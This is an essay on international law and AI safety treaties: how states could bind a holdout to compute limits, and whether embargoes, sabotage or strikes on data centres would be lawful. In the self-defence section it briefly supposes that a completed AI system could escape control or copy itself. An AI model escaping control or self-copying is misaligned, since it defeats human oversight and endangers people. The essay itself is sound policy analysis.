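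Finke treats a state that refuses to join mainly as a reason for others to leave. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a party withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if a non-party gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators of an AI treaty would foresee this one, so they would need to write an exit clause instead. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and the parties would want to stay ahead.

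If a holdout were catching up, parties to MIRI's draft would try to stop it, while parties to Finke's could start racing again. Finke's approach respects the holdout's freedom but lets one state's refusal end everyone's restraint.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, argues that holdouts will become harder to manage. Diplomatic pressure, economic pressure or the threat of force might contain a few of them now. But if states that refuse inspection acquire enough untracked chips, a worldwide limit may become unworkable. AI researchers could also move to those states. Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by an estimated 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the lowest rate, in four years a training job that occupies 10,000 chips today would need only about 120.

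Barnett recommends acting early, while the chips are still concentrated in a few places. This makes it harder to bind a holdout, because the best time to apply pressure probably comes before the strongest evidence of danger exists.

### Critics of AI treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, say that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". This is legally wrong, since a treaty binds any state that ratifies it. Their real concern is that authoritarian governments would stay out or cheat while the United States gave up its lead. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Inspectors can track the scarce materials that nuclear weapons need, but checking AI might require access to models and code that companies guard closely.

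MIRI's draft answers part of this criticism. It limits computing power, which inspectors can measure, and relies on intelligence agencies and inspections instead of trust. However, it requires developers to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run above the lower threshold. McBride and Thierer think states would refuse that kind of access, and a leading AI power could raise the same objection in good faith.

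ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, also expects adversaries to keep building if they can. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* gives this as the reason a ban must cover everyone. McBride and Thierer conclude from much the same expectation that the United States should stay ahead. Their advice makes sense if the winner of the race can control what it builds, but winning would not protect the United States if nobody can control a superintelligence.

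Other critics object to the threat of force. The essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* prompted a debate about air strikes on data centres, in which one forum commenter pointed out that states had never signed an agreement threatening force to stop nuclear proliferation, although some had used force against it. The NPT has no such clause. According to the commentary on MIRI's draft, although similar agreements usually don't mention the possible use of force, an explicit warning deters better and allows the text to set limits.

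### What the parties could lawfully do

MIRI's draft treats a non-party as able to act "in violation of" its articles. Legally, a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined. What the parties may do to it depends on the measure:

| Measure | Against a holdout that has broken no rule | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips, rent out computing power or grant visas | Lawful | An earlier promise of trade or access |
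| Freezing the central bank's reserves | Probably unlawful | A breach by the holdout that justifies countermeasures |
| Hacking a training run to spoil it | Disputed, but probably unlawful | A breach by the holdout, if the hacking falls short of force |
| Seizing chips from its ships on the high seas | Unlawful | Its consent or Security Council authorisation |
| Bombing a data centre | Unlawful | Security Council authorisation, or an actual or imminent armed attack |

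Refusing to trade is unfriendly but normally lawful. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, the ICJ held that the American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did break a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Parties to an AI treaty would face a similar problem with fellow members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), because members generally may not ban exports to one another. World trade law has an exception for essential security interests, but governments disagree about its limits. China filed a complaint at the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that trade judges could not review its security decisions.

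States may take countermeasures only in response to a breach of international law, and declining to join a treaty is not a breach. A government that declines might still breach its customary duty of due diligence, for example by licensing a dangerous training run without assessing the risk. Other states could then use countermeasures to press it to assess the risk and add safeguards, but not to accept the treaty's threshold.

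The parties might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a broken promise even when the other state has done nothing wrong. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and necessity can never excuse aggression. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea because the feared dangers were too uncertain, but it added that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to happen. Necessity might therefore excuse the suspension of a trade agreement if scientists were nearly sure that a planned AI system would escape control. A disputed 10 per cent estimate would probably not be enough.

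Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that some operations, such as corrupting the data China uses to develop AI, would not violate the ban on force. Physically wrecking the machines would come much closer to violating it. Sabotage short of force may still be unlawful if it coerces another state in a matter that state is free to decide. A holdout's decision to train AI is such a matter if no rule forbids the training.

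### Self-defence against a data centre

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Just Security notes that the ban applies whatever technology is involved. Without Security Council authorisation, a state that uses force normally has to invoke Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act before superintelligence exists.

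Many lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes self-defence as a response to an "actual or imminent" armed attack. The classic test of imminence comes from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

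A data centre would not normally meet this test if its operators have neither aimed a weapon nor planned an attack. If the danger is that they will lose control of an AI system, their own government would be among the victims.

Advocates of pre-emptive action can reply that there may be no later chance to act, because a completed system could escape or copy itself. Some governments and scholars do consider an attack imminent when a state is about to lose its last opportunity to defend itself. But this interpretation only loosens the requirement for how soon the attack must be due, and still requires that somebody be preparing to attack.

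Reading Article 51 to cover any sufficiently terrible danger, whether or not anyone intends harm, would let states bomb one another's unsafe laboratories and power stations. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden in 1986, but hardly anyone would say that Sweden was entitled to destroy the reactor in 1985. Extinction would be far worse than Chernobyl, which gives states a strong reason to change the law or act through the Security Council, but it does not show that the law has already changed. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, calls for new rules on how states develop disruptive military technology, because he thinks the present law leaves most decisions at that stage to armies and their contractors.

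The self-defence claim would be stronger against a government that planned to use superintelligence to disarm or conquer its rivals, but the attacking state would still need evidence of a particular plan. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI treaty. The strike shows that a powerful state may be willing to use force against another state's programme, but not that the law allows it. Iran had also promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas a state that refused to join an AI treaty would have made no comparable promise.

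The same material proposes that the major powers announce in advance that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their people's lives. Such a warning might well prevent a war. But Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also forbids threats of force, and in 1996 the ICJ held that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful.

### Can a treaty authorise force against an outsider?

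The parties cannot remove a non-party's protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter by treaty, since their Charter duties override their other treaties. Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, parties promise not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression. That promise might stop China from protesting if the United States bombed a data centre in a non-party state, but the state itself could still call the attack aggression and defend itself.

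Article XII could also invalidate the rest of the agreement, because a treaty that conflicts with the peremptory ban on aggression is void as a whole. A court would probably avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only the force that the Charter already allows, which would give the parties no new power against states outside the agreement.

States can consent to some intervention on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. The parties to an AI agreement could accept similar intervention. But a state probably could not make this consent irrevocable, as MIRI's draft seems to require of states that withdraw. A government that had left the agreement could object that its consent had ended, and its attackers would then need another legal basis.

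The Security Council could provide a legal basis for enforcing the restriction against states that refuse it. MIRI's draft mentions an appeal to the Council among the steps that should normally come before force, but lets parties act without the Council's approval. Requiring that approval would bring the draft into line with the UN Charter, but it would also let a permanent member protect a reckless state with its veto.

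### What would strengthen the claim to bind a holdout

If a coalition claims that a holdout state should obey its rules, and not merely avoid endangering others, it has to show that those rules deserve obedience.

MIRI's draft is weakest on giving other states a voice. Most governments would have no vote on the threshold or on later amendments, even if they joined. China's 2025 proposal for an international AI organisation, the first formal one from a major power according to Völkerrechtsblog, took a different approach. The draft could give other states a say and still allow quick action. It already lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds for thirty days in an emergency, and a wider vote could then decide whether to keep the change. The parties could also hear a non-party's case before punishing it.

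More severe measures should require stronger evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. If that is roughly right, it easily justifies refusing to sell chips to a state that will not accept inspection. It would not justify bombing a particular data centre, because the estimate is about AI development in general, not the work at that site. The parties would need evidence about the project itself, and scientists from outside the coalition should be able to examine that evidence.

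A holdout that behaves safely should also share in the benefits. Under MIRI's draft, parties may keep using existing AI and can seek exemptions for uses such as medicine, but a non-party could not buy chips even if it obeyed every limit. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, exempted non-parties that complied with its controls. Another possible model is Taiwan, which the draft's commentary discusses. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The coalition could similarly offer chips to any non-party that accepts inspections.

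The draft improves on the NPT by setting more equal limits, because its threshold also applies to the United States and China. The two countries would still have an advantage, since they could keep using the powerful models they had already trained, subject to a limit on further training, and would supervise everyone else's new ones. A latecomer might reasonably ask for access to the existing models or for a seat on the Council.

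Regular review matters because a rule that was justified when states adopted it may stay in force after the danger has passed. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, and its conferences every three years can assess the agreement but not change it. Finke's fixed period gives doubtful states a better reason to accept limits. But, as Finke acknowledges, developers could spend that period preparing to race as soon as it ended.

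The coalition would lose most of its moral claim if its leaders secretly trained models above the threshold or used the chip ban to protect their own companies from competition, or if it turned away a state that offered to accept equivalent inspections. The dispute would then no longer be about safety, and the holdout could fairly call the treaty a cartel.

### If a small state refuses

Suppose the small state with one large data centre refuses an AI treaty that both leading AI powers have joined. The coalition could lawfully stop selling it chips, and would have a good moral case if it had first offered fair terms. But AI chips last several years, so an embargo might not prevent the next training run.

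The parties would have other lawful options. A state may forbid its own companies and citizens to do abroad what it bans at home, and the company that runs the data centre probably comes from a country that has joined, as do many of its engineers. The parties could also ask the Security Council for a binding order, which would have a reasonable chance of passing if the United States and China both wanted it. A very large data centre is hard to hide, so the parties should usually have time to try these measures before training begins.

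If all other measures failed and strong evidence showed that the training run would probably cause a worldwide catastrophe, a narrow strike might be morally defensible though unlawful. In 2000, an independent commission on Kosovo similarly called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia illegal but legitimate. States that act on such a judgement should admit that they are breaking the law and submit their evidence to outside review. If they claimed that their treaty had authorised the attack, they would encourage other alliances to claim the same authority.

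### If a leading AI power refuses

MIRI's draft offers little if the United States or China stays out, because its commentary says that no agreement would be viable without both. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. The participating states could still withhold what they controlled. If the United States refused to join, they would have considerable leverage through the chipmaking machines built in the Netherlands and the chip factories in Taiwan. China would be less exposed because it is building its own supply chain.

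A coalition led by the holdout's main rival would also struggle to appear impartial. It would need to publish its evidence and accept visible limits on itself, and the holdout might reasonably insist on an equal role in running the agreement. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China equal roles, so neither could object to the two-state council as smaller countries could. Either could still reject the threshold or argue that its own safeguards were as good.

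In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to give one country a monopoly on advanced AI, and call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend it as a way to turn the impulse to sabotage into stable deterrence. Fear of sabotage might restrain a leading AI power that had rejected every agreement, but the ban on the use of force would still apply to an attack on a data centre, as it would under a treaty.

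Destroying the data centres of a state that refused the restriction would also be dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such an attack would dramatically escalate tensions between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has typically taken place during wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders could miscalculate in a crisis, when they would have to decide quickly while handling huge amounts of AI-generated data. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so a coalition that bombed one of them to prevent a disputed catastrophe might cause another, and most of the people it endangered would have had no say in the decision.
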